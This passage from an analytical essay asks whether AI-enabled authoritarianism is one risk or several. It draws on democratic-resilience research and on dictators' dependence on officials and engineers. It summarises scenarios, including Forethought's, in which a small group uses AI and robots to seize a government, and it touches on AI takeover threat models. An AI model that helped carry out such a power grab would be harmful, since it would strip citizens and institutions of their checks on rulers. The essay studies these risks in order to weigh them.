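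If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, rulers will depend on officials for decades, and courts and voters will have time to respond. But their argument doesn't apply equally well to all three strands. It fits administration best, since a ministry resembles the firms and hospitals in their examples. They expressly leave out military AI because of its secrecy and special dynamics, yet the single-risk writers see the decisive danger in the armed forces.

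The speed limits also work less well under a ruler who does not care about errors. A hospital drops a bad prediction tool because patients suffer, doctors complain and regulators may act. An interior ministry that detains the wrong person may face none of these pressures. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives, or harmless people flagged as threats, to avoid missing a real one. Adoption could therefore be fastest where checks are weakest. Governments also do not need advanced AI for every kind of abuse, because a secret watch list can ruin lives even if a simple formula produces it.

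Narayanan and Kapoor name concentration of power, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarianism among the large risks that AI may bring. They consider these far more important than a takeover by machines if AI is a normal technology, because people and organisations would use AI to advance their own interests and so amplify existing instabilities. They think such risks are unlikely to threaten human survival. They list them alongside job losses and pollution of the information people rely on, and do not argue that the items on the list reinforce one another.

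In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that their thesis does not depend on progress stalling. They think it would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many limits on what such systems can do lie outside the systems themselves. In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of jobs but not of safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they state that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything, and that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders.

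The distinction between adopters and attackers matters because a would-be autocrat could be either. A president who wants software to replace the tax service is an adopter and has to rebuild an organisation. A small group that wants to break into a military network or stage a false emergency is an attacker. Slow adoption protects well against the president's plan but poorly against the group's. This difference suggests that the strands will develop at different speeds, with some dangers possible at short notice and others decades away. That supports the contingent-links view, but it is no reason to worry less about a coup.

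Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hard to test by measuring AI's abilities, because it would survive any breakthrough in them. In 2025, however, they made two firm predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Roberts told Truex in 2026 that there was plenty of evidence that AI writes very persuasively, perhaps more so than people. Pan doubted that the experimental results would carry over to real elections, where rival campaigns would all use AI and compete for the same limited attention. Experiments that change people's votes do not test the prediction directly, because switching sides need not be against a voter's interests. Even if the prediction is correct, it may offer limited protection, because propaganda can serve a ruler without persuading people to act against their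 interests in any obvious way.

Whether AI can automate its own development is another test of how separate these worries are, since Forethought expects weapons design, persuasion and hacking to advance together once it can. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* reports that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Its subtitle describes the support for this as early evidence from two case studies, which is too little to settle the matter. In late 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that AI able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year, but also might not. If it did, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would depend on such AI being unable, at least quickly, to get access to weapons and networks that people control.

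AI models spread much faster than organisational changes do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several AI models to break down arguments from a well-known technology podcast into their premises. They found that optimists and pessimists about AI's threat to human survival rarely disagreed about present facts and mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes. One of LeCun's premises was that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for any one actor to keep a decisive advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise wrote in May 2026 that adversaries, especially states, can catch up with the leading systems within months.

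If so, a few people would struggle to keep the exclusive access that Forethought fears, but the models would also reach more governments. Pan raised the possibility that AI will let more governments run mass surveillance at lower cost. The danger of one unbeatable ruler would probably fall, while the danger from many ordinary authoritarian rulers would rise.

### One label for several things

Political scientists call it concept stretching when a term covers more cases by meaning less in each. "AI-enabled authoritarianism" is open to this criticism because it covers both Dutch officials who secretly scored people for the risk of welfare fraud and the fictional project director in Forethought's scenario, whose robots surround the White House. The officials worked in an elected government and could wrongly accuse people of fraud, which a court or an appeal can correct. The director destroys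 the government itself, and would have had to be stopped before the army bought the robots. Studying one case therefore teaches little about how to prevent the other.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reason similarly about how AI might end human life or permanently deprive people of control over their future. They separate AI that acts against its makers' wishes from harmful human use, failures inside organisations and deployment under competitive pressure. These may have different causes or call for different safeguards. They write that the mechanisms can interact, but that this does not justify treating them as one. They also insist that evidence for one step towards disaster is not evidence for the whole sequence.

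One of their routes bears directly on political power. Important decisions pass to AI systems, people gradually lose meaningful influence, and the realistic ways to regain it disappear. The loss becomes permanent only after the last step. Handing over decisions does not by itself complete the sequence, since people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, or institutions that can change the arrangement.

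Concentration of power does not by itself make these worries a single danger. A prime minister might take control of a national camera network, buy partly autonomous drones and automate benefit claims, which would give her more power than her predecessors had. If she then loses an election and leaves, and the next parliament breaks up her databases, the country has corrected the problem. Showing that her three projects were a single danger would require evidence that together they stopped the election, the parliament or the courts from doing their work.

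Writers who see a single risk can reply that this is their claim. Hadshar, for example, argues that economic dependence and public confusion make people less able to resist a power grab. Sienicki and Sienicki do not rule out such an outcome and accept that gradual delegation could end in permanent loss. Their argument shows what the single-risk view has to prove but does not show that it is impossible to prove. Waiting for proof is risky, because the clearest evidence that correction has failed would come too late to act on. Treating the worries separately can also hide links between them. An inspector who examines only welfare software, for instance, may never learn that the police are copying its records.

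People already use "concentration of power" to mean different things. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* divides opinion on AI into three camps, which see it as overhyped, as a powerful but manageable technology, or as something that may become increasingly autonomous or superhuman. It places concentration of power among the main risks for the third camp. Narayanan and Kapoor, who belong to the second, also list it as a risk. For the third camp, the phrase refers to the effects of machines that might rival or surpass people, while for Narayanan and Kapoor it refers to what companies and politicians do with ordinary software. Evidence that the second kind of concentration is happening should not count as evidence that the first is near.

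This is the most direct argument for the contingent-links view against treating these dangers as a single risk. It has no bearing on how large each danger is.

### Rivalry and friendly hands

Some objections concern the political uses of presenting AI-enabled authoritarianism as a single frightening threat. Amodei's essay is an obvious target because it expresses fear of China and hope for a democratic lead. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, two barely controlled AI races are already under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and only money and physical limits hold them back. The objection is that talk of AI tyranny speeds up the race between the superpowers. Repression at home does not by itself mean that a government is about to attack another country, and a rival that sees democracies building AI weapons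 for defence may build more of its own. Governments that are racing are then less willing to accept the courts and inspectors who might restrain them at home.

The other half of the charge is that the threat becomes a reason to put AI in a few trusted hands. Narayanan and Kapoor object to "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. They argue that protecting against a rogue superintelligence would require central control, whereas protecting against people who use AI to undermine democracy requires keeping power dispersed, often by making AI more widely available. A government that centralises control to guard against a rogue superintelligence can therefore increase the danger to democracy.

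In their May 2026 essay, they add that such controls would have to expand. Rivals catch up within months, so a government serious about stopping the spread would extend the controls from chips to open-weight models, and then perhaps to what researchers may publish. They regard a measure as extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harms, burdens people who have not caused them, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of state also uses emergency powers to get rid of the legislature. Carrozza and colleagues worry that democracies that believe AI has made autocrats all-powerful may stop supporting the people in those countries who still speak out.

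The reply is that a danger can be real even if people exploit it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of the many terrorist bombings that followed the invention of dynamite, which prompted the FBI to expand its surveillance. People could object to the surveillance without denying that the bombings were a real danger. The single-risk view also doesn't require anyone to trust a friendly power, since Forethought and Amodei both count democratic governments among the dangers.

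One can also suspect the motives of those who call these worries separate. Companies that sell cameras and scoring software benefit if the public sees each purchase as separate and neutral, and Carrozza and colleagues note that the firms supplying surveillance systems to authoritarian governments also operate in democracies.

The charge is stronger against particular remedies. A ban on selling chips to China may slow a rival, but it does not restrain the American government or the companies that keep the chips. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, which they would strengthen through a free press, competition among developers and several regulators instead of one. They would also cautiously encourage open models. Those models might help a Chinese citizen get round a censor, as Pan hopes, but police forces can download them too.

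## The case from political science that democratic checks hold

Narayanan and Kapoor want to make societies more resilient to AI. Political scientists have long studied a related kind of resilience, the ability of democracies to survive leaders who want to stay in power for good. Several think democracies are sturdier than recent headlines suggest. They point to reasons such leaders usually fail and to a century of data on when democracies collapse.

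### Why power-hungry leaders meet resistance

Suppose a president wants a third term that the constitution forbids. She needs the legislature to propose an amendment, the supreme court to let it stand and regional governors to run the election. Many of these people do not owe their jobs to her, since some judges took office before she did, governors have their own voters, and opposition legislators won their seats by running against her. The court can block the amendment, the legislature can hold up her budget until she drops the idea, and voters can punish her party at the next local elections.

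A president's rivals use democratic checks because they gain by doing so, whether or not they care about the constitution. An opposition leader who lets the president rule for life gives up his own chance at the job, and so does an ambitious minister in the president's own party.

In *Why Democracies Survive*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) argue that a leader who came to power in a competitive election can stay indefinitely only by defeating the parties and voters who made it competitive. They expect resistance from rival parties and from former supporters who balk at open dictatorship. Rafael Correa of Ecuador had won three presidential elections by 2013 and looked likely to stay for life, but by 2017 he had to abandon his re-election plans and back Lenín Moreno instead. Moreno won, reversed much of what Correa had done, and in 2021 handed power to an elected opponent.

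Hybrid regimes often change too. Brownlee and Miao cite a 2018 study by Christopher Carothers of 35 such regimes. By then, more than half had become electoral democracies, and fewer than a fifth had settled into the rule of a single party under one dictator. Levitsky and Way (2024) give an example from Ukraine in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*. In 2018 President Petro Poroshenko tried to declare martial law, apparently to delay an election. Even his allies objected, the vote went ahead, and he lost heavily to Volodymyr Zelensky.

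Checks can also fail. Stokes (2026), in *为什么民选领导人颠覆民主*, the Chinese edition of an essay from the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that resistance requires opposition politicians, civic organisations, courts and voters to act together. Each may prefer to let another go first. The checks also need power bases that are separate in practice. A legislator who needs the president's endorsement to keep his seat has little to gain by opposing the president. Once a leader has filled the courts with friends, he can use them against the other checks, for instance by having them disqualify rival candidates.

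### Rich democracies and old democracies

The best-known finding in this literature is that democracies are more likely to survive in richer countries. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, studied 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990. They found strong evidence that economic growth helps existing democracies survive, but little evidence that it turns dictatorships into democracies. Where income per head was below $1,000 a year, in 1985 prices, a democracy had a 12.5% chance of ending in any given year and could expect to last eight years. Between $1,001 and $2,000, the yearly chance was 5.7% and the expected life was about eighteen years.

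No democracy fell in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level. Of the 69 democracies below it, 39 fell.

Przeworski and Limongi offer what they call an intuitive explanation. Groups competing over a country's income can accept election results and get a share, or fight for a dictatorship and try to get everything. Extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, so winning everything is worth less in a rich country. Rich countries also take longer to recover from the destruction a fight causes. Fighting is therefore more attractive to people in poor countries.

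The claim that democracy in rich countries is "impregnable" is too strong. If the true risk of collapse had been 0.4% a year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in 736 years of observations, and that risk adds up to nearly 8% over two decades. The link between income and democracy also varies by region. *Level of Development and Democracy*, a study of Latin America from 1945 to 1996, found that income was a poor guide to which countries were democratic.

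Later data include some failures among richer countries, most prominently Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had taken over the political system by about 2018. Turkey was then 70% richer than Argentina had been in 1975. To find out whether Turkey was an exception, Brownlee and Miao analysed 235 periods of democratic rule between 1920 and 2019. They estimated that an average democracy of the early twenty-first century had a little over a one-in-three chance of surviving for twenty years at an income of $1,000 per head, rising to 60% at $5,000, 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. They also found that democracies had become slightly safer overall since 2000, because the yearly risk of a military coup had fallen by 0.9 percentage points while the risk of a takeover by an elected leader had risen by 0.6.

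Daniel Treisman of the University of California, Los Angeles, reached a similar conclusion in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023). The models in his earlier manuscript, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), predict the yearly risk of democratic breakdown from a country's income, its growth, how long it has been democratic, how often its democracy has failed before and how democratic its neighbours are. For the United States, the yearly risk was about 0.04% using the Polity project, which scores governments from −10 to +10, 0.07% using V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy, and 0.6% for losing Freedom House's rating of "free". On the Polity measure, democracy was 115 times more likely to fail in Germany in 1932 than in the United States in 2018. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% to raise the risk to that of Chile in 1972, the year before its coup.

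To test whether simple models could forecast democratic breakdowns, Treisman fitted them to data up to 1999, using income and state capacity (how well a government can administer its territory). He then used each democracy's income and state capacity in later years to predict the breakdowns from 2000 to 2018. On the Polity measure, the models predicted 22 breakdowns and 22 occurred. The corresponding figures were 24 and 22 on the Freedom House measure, and 30 and 31 on a third index. On the V-Dem measure, however, the model predicted 19 and 40 occurred. Apart from the V-Dem result, recent breakdowns look like what one would expect after many poor countries became democracies in the 1990s.

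Treisman also tested the belief that democracies decline when citizens stop supporting them. Where he could measure it, falling support seemed to matter in electoral democracies, which hold free elections but have weaker checks on leaders between elections. He found no effect in liberal democracies, which also have strong courts and legislatures. This is somewhat reassuring about AI propaganda in established democracies, if the propaganda works by turning people against democracy in general rather than by winning votes for one leader.

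Levitsky and Way (2023), in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, argue that most countries that became democratic between 1975 and 2000 have remained so, even though the favourable conditions that helped them democratise have passed. Their 2024 article gives two reasons. First, economic development creates companies, unions and other organisations with their own resources, which makes it very hard for a leader to monopolise control. Of the 53 high-income countries that did not depend mainly on oil, Freedom House rated all but Hungary and Singapore as free in 2022. Second, would-be autocrats in poor countries are often too weak to hold on to power, because their ruling parties split and their officials cannot effectively rig elections or suppress protests.

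### Decline without collapse

Attempts to undermine democracy are more common than successful ones. In a 2020 study that Brownlee and Miao cite, Kurt Weyland examined thirty populist leaders in the Americas and Europe and found that only six had "suffocated democracy". Brownlee and Miao themselves studied 2000 to 2019, counting a country as backsliding if its score on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy fell by at least 0.1. Of the thirty cases they found, 22 did not end in breakdown. They also found twenty breakdowns without prior backsliding, so backsliding was a poor warning sign.

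Vanessa Boese and colleagues, who work with V-Dem's data, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2020 working paper, they found that more than two thirds of the democracies that began to decline eventually broke down. They treat resilience as having two stages, first avoiding decline and then, if decline begins, avoiding breakdown. A democracy's chance of breaking down is therefore the chance that it begins to decline multiplied by the chance that the decline ends in breakdown. Suppose, for illustration, that one democracy in ten begins to decline. With Boese's rate of two thirds, about 7% of all democracies would break down. With the rate in Brownlee and Miao's data, 8 in 30, under 3% would.

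Part of the disagreement comes from the periods studied. Boese and colleagues start in 1900, so they include the interwar years, when democracy was unusually fragile. Brownlee and Miao stop in 2019, so a democracy still declining then counts as having survived. The two teams may also have set different thresholds for when a decline begins. The gap between their figures is too wide to treat either one as the chance that a backsliding democracy will fail.

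Scholars worry most about executive aggrandisement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on his own office one at a time. Nancy Bermeo, who wrote an influential 2016 article on backsliding, applies the term to state-led damage to any institution that sustains a democracy, so a country can backslide a long way while still holding elections. Such leaders often leave the legislature open and let some rival parties compete, so observers may not agree on what is happening until it is too late. This makes Stokes's coordination problem harder, because there may never be a moment when everyone can see that it is time to act. In *Questioning Backsliding*, her 2022 reply to Brownlee and Miao, Bermeo called their forecasts "relatively positive" and raised questions about how to assess backsliding and how it involves the military.

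Other critics questioned what counts as survival. *The Danger Is Real* (2022), another reply, argues that Brownlee and Miao were premature to list Hungary and the United States as survivors. *Power, Performance, and Legitimacy* calls Hungary under Viktor Orbán "a very clever autocracy" because his party controlled nearly all the media and had politicised the courts and the civil service. That essay nonetheless accepts that most liberal democracies had held up over the previous fifteen years. *The Value of “Tyrannophobia”* (2022) argues that the line between backsliding and breakdown is less sharp than Brownlee and Miao's argument requires.

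In *A Quiet Consensus*, Brownlee and Miao kept their main conclusion but admitted that they had underestimated the threat backsliding poses to human rights. This matters for AI-enabled authoritarianism, which can occur in any type of regime. A government could use face recognition to harass opponents for ten years, then lose an election and leave office peacefully. The country would appear in the data as a democracy that survived, although the people harassed would have suffered the abuse that the term describes.

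### How far has democracy declined?

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the bleakest picture. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and finds that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005. The level of democracy for the average person in the world has fallen back to where it was in 1978.

The last of these claims depends on whether the average is weighted by population. If every country counts equally, democracy has declined 10% since its peak in 2012, and the world is back at its 1995 level. Weighting by population gives a 30% decline since 2003 and a return to the 1978 level that Nord and colleagues report. Levitsky and Way objected to population weighting in a 2024 article, when V-Dem's comparison was with 1986. They pointed out that the weighted figures depend on India, and that V-Dem emphasized them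 only when they began to make the trend look worse. In V-Dem's own data, there were 96 democracies in 2017 and 90 in 2022, but only 44 in 1986. The latest count is 87, so the decline is still slow.

The other dispute is over the experts who give the scores. V-Dem asks thousands of them to rate countries. Andrew Little and Anne Meng proposed relying on facts that anyone can check, such as whether incumbents lose elections and how governments treat journalists. They worried that experts immersed in news about backsliding might judge more harshly over time, even if the countries had not changed. Levitsky and Way report that, by Little and Meng's count, incumbents have lost power to the opposition at about the same rate since the late 1990s. They add that outsiders cannot tell why experts made particular choices. V-Dem put Malaysia, where power had changed hands three times since 2018, in the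 same category as Russia.

Counting election defeats also has a weakness, because it misses what a government does between elections. An incumbent who has bullied the courts for years can still lose. Levitsky and Way reply that a large decline in civil liberties would almost certainly have shown up in election results. This is a reasonable argument about the world as a whole, but in any one country the effect may take years to appear.

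The United States is now the hardest case for both sides. Nord and colleagues no longer classify it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years. Its score fell by 24% in a single year, and it dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*. The worst decline was in the legislature's power to constrain the president, a measure that lost a third of its value in 2025 and reached its lowest level in more than a century. Elections remained stable "for now", so one check in the resilience argument has weakened badly while another still works. Treisman's models had put the chance of such a change very low. Either a historically rare event occurred, the models left out something important, or the experts scored the country too harshly.

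By 2025, Levitsky and Way had become much more worried about the United States. In *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, Kaufman cites their article from that year when he discusses whether the country could become a "competitive authoritarian regime", which keeps a democratic façade but in which neither the constitution nor voters can hold those in power to account. Kaufman sees important obstacles to this but thinks people should take the possibility very seriously. This worry is consistent with the earlier work on resilience, which was about most democracies, not every one. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical theories would have pointed to the danger in the West all along.

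The right weighting depends on the question. Counting each country once makes sense for estimating how likely a typical democracy is to fail. But the writers who fear a single connected risk worry most about the few states that have, or could seize, the most capable AI, and most democracies are not among them. V-Dem's average weighted by economic size is a better, though still crude, guide to those states. It has fallen by over 36% since 2000, and the sharp drop from 2024 to 2025 is mainly due to the United States.

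### What "AI raises the risk" could mean

An invented example shows how far a risk can rise while most democracies still survive. It is purely illustrative and estimates nothing about a real country. If a democracy has the same chance p of breaking down every year, the chance that it breaks down at some point in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a democracy has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, its chance of failing within twenty years is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance is about 18%. If AI caused this increase in each of the 87 democracies in V-Dem's count, about 16 would fail in twenty years instead of about 8, and about 71 would still be democracies. It would then be accurate to say both that AI had nearly doubled the number of collapses and that democracy had proved resilient. The yearly risk would have to reach about 3.4%, nearly seven times the starting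 figure, before a democracy was more likely than not to fail within twenty years.

These numbers are close to the historical average. Brownlee and Miao counted 28 breakdowns between 2000 and 2019. If there were about 115 democracies in a typical year, roughly Freedom House's count for the 2010s, that is a little over 1% a year. The risk varies greatly around that average, however. Treisman's yearly figures for the United States add up to a risk of less than 1% over twenty years on the Polity measure, and about 11% for losing the rating of "free".

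A doubling of the risk would take a long time to show up in the statistics. Among 87 democracies, the lower rate would produce about two breakdowns in five years and the higher rate about four. Even at the lower rate, chance alone would produce four or more about one time in six. So a normal count of breakdowns in 2031 would be little evidence of whether AI had made democracies more fragile.

The formula also treats each country's risk of democratic failure as independent of the others'. Brownlee and Miao quote Samuel Huntington's estimate that nearly two thirds of the world's democracies collapsed in the 1920s and 1930s, when fascist movements, economic depression and foreign conquest hit many countries in a short time. If leaders in dozens of countries acquired the same new tools within a few years, failures might cluster in the same way, and the long-run average could look reassuring until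 they began.

### Extending the record to advanced AI

None of the countries in these studies had AI that could do the work of soldiers or officials. Przeworski and Limongi's data end in 1990 and Brownlee and Miao's in 2019, and even V-Dem's latest figures cover only the first few years of modern chatbots. The record does include the spread of the internet, social media and automated cameras. Using patterns estimated from data up to 1999, along with each democracy's income and state capacity in later years, Treisman predicted the number of breakdowns from 2000 to 2018 almost exactly on three of his four measures. The digital tools of those years did not visibly raise the failure rate on those three measures, though they may have done so on the fourth, V-Dem's.

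Some parts of the argument should still hold in a world with far more capable AI. Politicians will presumably still want their rivals' jobs, and courts will still have the formal power to rule against the government. Extra wealth may also still matter less to people who are already rich, although this will not deter someone who wants power more than wealth.

Whether national wealth would keep protecting democracy is less clear. Levitsky and Way argue that development protects democracy by spreading resources among many people and organisations, so they leave out oil states, where a government can grow rich without spreading them. AI revenue could also let a government do this, as Hadshar fears, and a country's high income would then offer little protection. Przeworski and Limongi also assume that a fight for power is highly destructive. A small group that could take over without a war would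 lose much less, and whether it could do so depends largely on whether soldiers and officials could still refuse to cooperate.

AI seems most likely to undermine Levitsky and Way's other reason for resilience, the weakness of autocrats in poor countries. A government that could buy working surveillance or a competent tax service might no longer be too weak to entrench itself. But in some of Treisman's models, democracies with more capable states were less likely to break down. He could not properly separate this from the effect of income, because rich countries tend to have capable states. If software gives a poor democracy the administration of a rich one without the independent businesses and civic groups that usually come with wealth, neither finding shows whether that democracy would be more or less likely to survive.

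Treisman warned that his estimates hold only if past patterns continue, so the record is more useful as a starting point than as a forecast. If AI multiplied his figure of 0.04% a year for the United States by ten, the risk would be 0.4% a year, or nearly 8% over two decades. Data on past democracies can help justify the 0.04%, but the factor of ten has to come from evidence about how AI affects particular institutions and the people who run them.

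## Whether AI frees rulers from depending on other people

The single-risk view depends on this question more than on any other. If rulers still need many people to cooperate, those people can withhold cameras, drones and administrative software from them, but if they don't, a small group could govern a country that wants to be rid of it. Political scientists who study dictatorship worked on this problem long before AI, mostly by asking how a ruler can stop his own helpers from overthrowing him.

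### Able subordinates and loyal ones

A dictator needs a good general to win wars and put down revolts, but a good general is also the person best placed to seize power. A mediocre one who owes the dictator everything is safer but worse at the job. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off, and it applies to police chiefs and finance ministers as well as generals. Dictators have reason to fear insiders. Coups by insiders were the most common way for autocrats to lose power from 1945 to the late 1980s, Feldstein said in an interview published by the Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group.

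Suppose a dictator is choosing between two generals. The able one would defeat nine revolts in ten but has a 10% chance of staging a coup himself. The mediocre one would defeat only seven in ten, but his chance of staging a coup is 1%. If r is the chance that a revolt breaks out, the dictator's chance of falling is roughly 0.10 + 0.1r with the able general and 0.01 + 0.3r with the mediocre one. The able general is the better choice only when r is above 45%. If software that reads the generals' messages cut the able general's chance of a coup to 4%, he would be the better choice whenever r is above 15%. AI could therefore strengthen a regime without taking over anyone's job, by making it safer to appoint able people.

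*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model of dictatorship in which repression reduces the immediate threat to the ruler but raises the future stakes. With more at stake, he cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence. He then makes worse decisions, and better-informed subordinates cannot stop them. By this logic, if AI made repression easier, a dictator would have more reason to surround himself with yes-men, for as long as he still needed to appoint people.

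A ruler's dependence on insiders can restrain him, but it can also make him more violent. Kaire found that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening their economies, and he traces this to party officials and officers who feared that a new business class would displace them. Where those insiders were strong, the dictator had to keep their support or risk a coup.

Coups also depend on what people expect one another to do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers, so each tries to join the side he thinks the others will join. A small group can win if it convinces the rest that it has already won, which is why plotters hurry to the broadcasting station. Monitoring would hinder plotters because officers who assume that software reads their messages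 will not sound one another out. An officer who cannot learn what his colleagues think has good reason to stay loyal, even if most of them privately share his doubts.

### Watching officials and replacing them

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier apply the trade-off to AI in *The AI Autocrat* (Foreign Affairs, 1 October 2026; listed in Schneier's *Essays*, 2026). They think AI offers autocrats two ways to escape it, monitoring and substitution. Monitoring lets a ruler keep able subordinates and catch those who shirk, steal or plot. Substitution replaces the subordinate with a machine, leaving no one in that job to betray him. Gunitsky's separate academic paper treats both as ways of aligning a ruler's agents with his wishes.

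Rulers have long spied on their officials, but informants have their own interests and may lie to settle scores or to get an official's job. Software can detect changes in an official's spending or meetings and has no such motives. Roberts made a similar point to Truex about surveillance of the public, where machines can replace people who have other incentives.

Gunitsky's main example of monitoring is a Chinese system called Zero Trust. It compared records from over 150 government databases and linked 8,700 officials to embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, and Gunitsky thinks this was probably because it worked too well.

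This case supports both sides in part. The software apparently found a lot of real corruption, but it could keep running only while the officials it exposed tolerated it. A central government that ran the system itself and cared less about upsetting local officials might have kept it. Corruption is also easier to find than disloyalty, because stolen money leaves traces in property and company records, while a colonel who has privately decided to stay in his barracks during the next crisis may leave none.

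Rulers must also decide how suspicious the software should be. In surveillance of the public, Anastasopoulos and Lian write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), a low threshold catches harmless people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. They argue that AI does not remove the ruler's uncertainty and only makes him choose which of these weaknesses to accept. In their account, Chinese authorities have swung between tightening and abrupt loosening. The choice is even harder when the suspects are insiders, because a wrongly accused general has troops he could turn against the ruler.

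Most of the evidence that AI is replacing the people rulers depend on consists of announcements. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian state network RT, told an interviewer that a growing number of its anchors do not exist, and she was pleased that nobody could arrest them. Generated anchors also cannot protest, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022 when she ran onto the set of the evening news on Russia's Channel One with a sign against the war in Ukraine. But Ovsyannikova was an editor, and a network that generates its anchors still has editors.

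Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates set a two-year target for handing half of the federal government's operations to autonomous AI agents. The Russian figure is an estimate of what AI could do, and the Emirati target is not due until 2028. Half of a government's operations may also account for much less than half of its power, since software that renews driving licences, for example, handles many operations without giving the ruler any new hold over people.

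Democracies are moving in the same direction. In a June 2026 essay collected on Schneier's page, Nathan Sanders and Schneier report that the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration. They regard this as a massive transfer of decisions from people to machines, including decisions about individual freedom and nuclear reactor safety. But the number of uses does not show how many officials have lost any power to decide.

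China's new law on ethnic unity reaches into classrooms and homes, where it forbids parents to pass on ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez argues in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce it on that scale. But he tested some Chinese models and found that they would write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. The state is building datasets in minority languages to fix this, so it still needs people who know those languages, many of whom presumably belong to the minorities that the law targets.

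An official can also soften a law without openly refusing to apply it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about how people could lose influence as AI spreads, points out that officials can use judgment even when the law is rigid. A clerk may overlook a late form because the applicant's mother has just died. The paper argues that states have served their citizens' interests largely because they needed people at every level, as officials, taxpayers and willing participants. It credits that need with pushing some autocracies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, to invest in education, which later helped them become democracies.

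Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, also worry about losing this discretion. They borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor, where neither state nor society overpowers the other. Highly capable AI could push a country out of the corridor, towards either a despotic state with far greater powers of control or a weak one that loses its legitimacy to private groups with their own AI. A government could buy faster software and lose the leniency that clerks sometimes show, even with no dictator involved. This gives some support to the contingent-links view of how automation begins, but the next ruler would still inherit offices in which nobody is left to object.

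### The engineers as a new palace guard

Gunitsky and Schneier do not believe either way out will work. Somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and a ruler cannot judge such technical work. They call these engineers and data scientists "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors and came to sell the throne. The engineers of a surveillance system decide which threats it flags and how it presents them to the ruler, and they can change either without anyone in the palace noticing. A dictator who tried to stop depending on thousands of unreliable people would end up depending on a few whose work he understands even less.

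Russia's behaviour after the invasion of Ukraine suggests that rulers know how hard engineers are to replace. When IT specialists began to leave the country, the Kremlin deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Seven months later it spared them the partial mobilisation. A regime needs only a few engineers to run a given system but cannot tell in advance which few, so it has to look after the entire profession. These privileges show that engineers are valuable, but not that they have power over the Kremlin, which also had an economic reason to keep them.

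When Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, sent his men towards Moscow in June 2023, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a similar crisis, a future ruler may depend on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera feeds. Engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours. On Singh's account of coups, officers decide during those hours which side is going to win, so the delay might help the plotters as much as capturing a television station once did.

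The scenario is hypothetical, and rulers have ways to guard against it. They can hire competing teams to check each other's work, just as they have long kept rival secret services. The engineers would also have trouble trusting one another, as plotters usually do.

Even if rulers still depend on engineers, that dependence may not protect citizens. When the Praetorian Guard abandoned Nero, it backed another emperor and did not bring back the republic. A conscript facing a crowd may see his neighbours in it, but an engineer can monitor a brutal system's error rates and keep it running for years without meeting anyone it harms. If only the engineers can refuse, the ruler still depends on other people, but the public has lost most of those who had some reason to take its side.

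Single-risk writers also answer that more capable AI could do the engineers' work. In Forethought's scenario, the project director replaces his researchers with AI systems before he moves against the president. Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future, and in the summer of 2026 he spoke with a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon run themselves. Both sides therefore accept that a ruler needs engineers until AI can replace them, and they mostly disagree about when that will be. Forethought's Tom Davidson does not treat an AI-enabled coup as likely. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives an estimate of 10% over the next 30 years.

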